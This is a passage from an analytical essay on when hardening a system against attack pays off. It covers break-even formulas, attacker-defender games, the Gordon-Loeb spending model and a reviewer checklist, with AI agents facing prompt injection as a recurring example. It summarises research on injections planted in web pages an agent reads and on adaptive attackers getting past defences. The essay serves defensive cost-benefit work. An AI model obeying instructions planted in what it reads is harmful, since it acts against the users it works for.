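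OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it judges whether customers are safe and earns money when it approves them. Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full abilities. Naming them might make them targets, but outsiders cannot check the choice without the names. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* says that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model may be, not who gets to use it. An outside body could confidentially review a sample of the companies' decisions, and check how many qualified applicants they turn away and how long the others wait.

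## Deciding whether to harden, and how much

How often attacks occur largely determines whether a misuse filter, a restricted agent or extra satellite fuel is worth its drawbacks. A short formula gives the attack rate at which the benefits of hardening start to outweigh the drawbacks.

### The break-even rate

The formula needs four quantities. The last three must share a unit, such as dollars or completed tasks.

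- p is the chance that somebody attacks during a given task, day or mission.
- D is the value that hardening takes away when nobody attacks.
- G is the value that hardening saves when somebody does, after subtracting any performance it costs during the attack.
- K is the extra expense, which the owner pays either way.

Hardening gains G with probability p, loses D the rest of the time, and always costs K. It pays when:

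pG − (1 − p)D − K > 0

which rearranges to:

p > (D + K) / (D + G)

Suppose hardening an AI agent lowers the share of tasks it completes by 7 percentage points, whether or not it is attacked. Attacks on the standard agent succeed half the time, and each successful attack does as much harm as losing 100 tasks. The hardened agent blocks every attack, and K is zero.

D is then 0.07 of a task. The owner of the standard agent loses an average of 50 tasks per attack, so G is 50 − 0.07, or 49.93. The break-even rate is 0.07 / 50 = 0.14%, so hardening is worthwhile if attackers target more than about one task in 714.

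If the protection is only half as effective as claimed, it saves 25 tasks per attack instead of 50, and the break-even rate doubles to 0.28%, or one task in 357. If adaptive attackers get past it 96% of the time, hardening is worthwhile only when they target more than 3.5% of tasks, or one in 29.

The harm from a successful attack matters just as much. For example, CaMeL's break-even rate of about 87% is based only on completed tasks. If each successful attack also did harm equal to the value of 100 completed tasks, the rate would fall to about 0.5%.

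### Estimating the numbers

An owner can measure D by running the same ordinary tasks with and without the protection, but researchers often skip this step. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for the memory that agents keep between tasks, found that most papers on such defences report only how well the defences stop attacks. None reported all three of the following: the change in accuracy, the extra tokens, and the share of harmless memories wrongly quarantined.

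As with the image classifiers, the choice of baseline affects D. *The Price of Safety* cites an attack detector that cut an agent's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of 27.5 points. The undefended agent in the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues scored 83.0%, and against that baseline the same 41.5% would be a loss of 41.5 points.

K is easier to estimate, but it can distract from the other numbers. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, puts the extra expense at $1,100 to $5,500 a month for a service with 100,000 queries a month. If an incident costs $100,000, the defence pays for itself by preventing one every 18 to 91 months. The paper presents this as easy to achieve because published attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against undefended systems. But the number of incidents also depends on how often people attack, which the success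 rate doesn't measure. The calculation also leaves out D. If the defence turned away 1% of legitimate queries, each worth a dollar, that would add $1,000 a month.

The attack rate, p, is usually the hardest number to find. When Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections, many of its early results were false positives, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks. The formula can't use that increase without a starting level, but the increase suggests that any estimate of p will go out of date. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns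 against treating the problem as one that a company can solve and then stop working on.

Each owner's p also depends on what the agent reads. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that a website's owner, its contributors and outside attackers can all plant instructions in its pages. An agent that reads ten web pages per task would reach the 0.14% break-even rate if about one page in 7,000 carried an attack.

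Counting past incidents will probably underestimate the number of successful attacks, because they can go unnoticed. In tests of *SecPO* (2026), a method of training models against prompt injection, the user's task was also completed in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark.

### When attackers respond to the defence

The formula assumes that hardening doesn't affect p, but attackers can change their plans when they see a defence. If attackers target 0.3% of tasks, the standard agent loses an average of 0.15 of a task to attacks per task attempted. The hardened agent whose protection is half as good as claimed loses 0.075 to attacks and 0.07 to D, a total of 0.145, so hardening is barely worthwhile.

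Hardening is well worthwhile if attackers give up and go elsewhere, because the hardened agent's loss falls to 0.07. But if they respond by trying twice as often, its loss rises to 0.22, and the owner would have done better not to harden it.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, studied this response with a game adapted from a Cold War model that dates from around 1951 at RAND. The defender moves first and decides how much to spend, which determines the chance s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then chooses the number of attempts, y, that gives the largest expected profit:

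profit = prize × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cost per attempt × y

With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 per attempt, the formulas give these results. (The model allows fractions of an attempt.)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Most profitable number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 86% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 64% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 38% |
| 9.5% or less | 0 | 0% |

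At first, better protection leads the attacker to make more attempts, because winning the same prize takes more of them. The chance of a break-in still falls with each row of the table, so an owner who sees more attempts after hardening should not conclude that it has failed. Once protection is strong enough, the prize is not worth even one attempt. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence.

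A defence can therefore be useful without being impenetrable. The SecPO training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. That would put off somebody who expected to make $20 from each success, but not somebody after $1,000. (The averages cover only successful attacks, so the full cost to an attacker, including failures, is higher.)

Deterrence can also cost more than it is worth. In a model by Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. If the attacker wins, the harm continues until the defender repairs the system. The attacker stays away when:

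discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per day × search speed / cost of searching

Suppose the right-hand side is 4, and the defender takes an average of one day to find a flaw and one day to repair a break-in. The chance of a break-in is then 50%. Halving either time lowers it to 29%. Faster repair also shortens each break-in, so halving the repair time cuts the expected time under the attacker's control from 0.5 days to 0.15, while halving the discovery time cuts it only to 0.29.

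Suppose each day of a break-in costs the defender $80,000 and the repair rate is fixed. The defender should pay for full deterrence if raising the discovery rate by one per day costs $10,000 or less. If it costs between $10,000 and $20,000, the defender should buy some extra protection and tolerate some attacks. At $20,000 or more, the defender should buy no extra protection.

Both games assume that the attacker knows how good the defence is and wants only profit. They describe criminals better than they describe pranksters or a state that would spend almost any amount to blind a satellite.

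### When nobody knows the attack rate

An owner who can't estimate p may still be able to give a range. Suppose attackers will target between 0.01% and 0.2% of the agent's tasks, and the protection works as claimed. This table shows the losses over 10,000 tasks, measured in tasks. Regret is how much more a choice loses than the best choice for that attack rate.

| | Loss at 0.01% | Loss at 0.2% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
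|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Hardened agent | 700 | 700 | 700 | 650 |

An owner who wants the smallest worst loss should harden the agent. An owner who wants the smallest regret should keep the standard agent, because the avoidable loss is 650 tasks if the owner hardens and attacks are rare, but only 300 if the owner doesn't harden and attacks are common.

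The worst-case rule makes sense when a single bad outcome could ruin the owner, but anyone can use it to justify hardening by assuming a high enough attack rate. The least-regret rule accounts for wasted protection, but it also depends on the assumed range of attack rates. If the upper end of that range were above about 0.27%, both rules would favour hardening.

A third option, a lighter defence, can do better than both. Suppose it lowers task completion by 2 points and stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded. It would lose 220 tasks at the low rate and 600 at the high one, giving it the smallest worst loss and the smallest regret of the three.

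### How much to spend

Most protection comes in degrees. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of data. They defined the net benefit of spending z as:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, S(z, v) is that chance after it spends z, and L is the damage multiplied by the chance of an attack. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

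*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a hypothetical appliance maker. One of its databases has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, and spending z million dollars divides that chance by 1 + z. The first million lowers the chance to 10%, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The second reduces it by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. A fifth would reduce it by only about $0.7 million, less than the million spent, so the firm stops at $4 million, or 20% of the $20 million it expected to lose without the spending.

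Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best amount is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. People often quote this as a general rule, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The firm faces one threat in one period, and its spending doesn't change the chance of an attack.
- The firm cares only about average losses, and no loss is catastrophic.
- Every dollar helps, but less than the one before.
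- The firm already has some security, so new protection has no large fixed cost.

These assumptions fit a shop's customer list much better than they fit a spy satellite. Gordon and Loeb say the model isn't meant for national assets whose loss could be catastrophic.

The 37% limit can fail even if the original assumptions hold. Mathematicians later proved that the limit applies whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a counterexample in which enough spending almost eliminates the threat, so the final dollars remove a growing percentage of the remaining risk. The best amount to spend can then approach 50% of the expected loss under the original assumptions, or 100% if one technical condition on the smoothness of S is relaxed. Willemson credits Kjell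 Hausken with the first counterexamples, although these departed further from the original model.

Attackers who respond to the defence can also push the best level of spending above 37% of the expected loss. In the game with a prize of 10, suppose the defender also stands to lose 10. Suppose too that an attempt has a 75% chance of success with no defence, and that spending z divides that chance by 1 + z. Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends spending about 1.7, or 23% of the expected loss from a single attack. But the attacker would then make several attempts, and the defender's total cost would be about 8.6. Spending about 6.9 would deter the attacker completely, so it is the better choice even though it is four times as much. Ebel and Mitra found that the best spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure.

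A more durable lesson from Gordon and Loeb is that the most vulnerable system is not always the best one to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability v is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it each dollar removes too little. The appliance maker's example, in which a database with an 80% chance of a breach gets less money than one with a 20% chance, appears to support this, but it assumes that $2 million would make the first database safer than the second. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the model needs a condition on how remaining vulnerability depends on the starting level, and a sensible condition would rule out that assumption.

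### Alternatives to one hardened system

The break-even formula compares a standard system with a hardened one. An owner should also consider the other options:

| Option | When it wins | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One hardened system | Attacks are common or come without warning | Protection that survives adaptive attackers |
| A second system | Only a few essential jobs must survive | Upkeep and regular practice |
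| A restricted mode | Attacks are rare and detectable | Warning before the harm is done |
| Protection by agreement | Opponents are few, known and have something to lose | A way to detect violations |
| Waiting | A serious threat is unlikely soon | A cheap retrofit that is quick to install |

**A restricted mode** can lose far fewer tasks than permanent hardening. Suppose an alarm switches the agent to its hardened version for 5% of tasks and catches 80% of attacks in time. With attacks on 0.2% of tasks, the owner loses 35 tasks in 10,000 to the restrictions and 200 to missed attacks, for a total of 235, compared with 700 under permanent hardening. Permanent hardening becomes the better choice if the alarm catches fewer than about a third of attacks, and an adaptive attacker will try to avoid setting it off. A restricted mode is also a poor choice when the attack is faster than the switch,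 as with a missile that reaches a satellite within minutes.

**A second system** does not affect the first one's ordinary performance, so D is zero and the break-even rate is K / G. It suits cases where the essential work is small, such as sending short orders to nuclear forces. The owner must pay for it every year, including years without an attack. Staff who never use it may forget how to, and it offers little protection if it shares a flaw, a supplier or a control centre with the first.

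**Protection by agreement** barely reduces the system's performance. But, like the satellite treaties, it may not outlast the peace, so an owner who relies on it should know what will protect the system if the other side withdraws.

Waiting to add protection saves money if the threat never appears. Suppose building protection in now costs $1 million and a retrofit would cost $3 million. If the retrofit would be ready before any harm occurred, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of needing it is below one in three. If attackers would do $5 million of damage first, waiting is cheaper only if that chance is below one in eight. Satellite planners warned in 1976 about the rising cost of retrofits, which is a reason to estimate that cost before deciding to wait.

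AI developers often do a version of this by repairing flaws as they find them. Majumdar and Chavan proved that this eventually fixes every flaw on a fixed, finite list if testers always have some chance of finding each one, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If there are 1,000 flaws and testers have at least a 1% chance of finding each one in every round, 1,152 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that none remain. But allowing a model longer conversations or new tools also introduces new flaws, so some may always remain. Repairing a flaw after an incident also doesn't prevent the harm to the first victim.

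### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Write down p, D, G and K in one unit, with a range for each and the name of whoever supplied it.
2. Check that D comes from ordinary work, with the same model or equipment tested with and without the protection. Ask which users lose most.
3. Recalculate the break-even rate with the protection half as good as claimed, and again with the result of an adaptive attack.
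4. Ask what attackers will do after they see the defence, including whether they will try more often or move to another target.
5. If nobody can defend an estimate of p, compare the worst losses and the largest regrets over a stated range.
6. Price at least one lighter defence and each of the alternatives. For a restricted mode, ask who or what gives the warning, and how early.
7. If the decision is to wait, get the retrofit's price and installation time in writing.
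8. Record who accepted the remaining risk, and set a date or an event that will reopen the decision.
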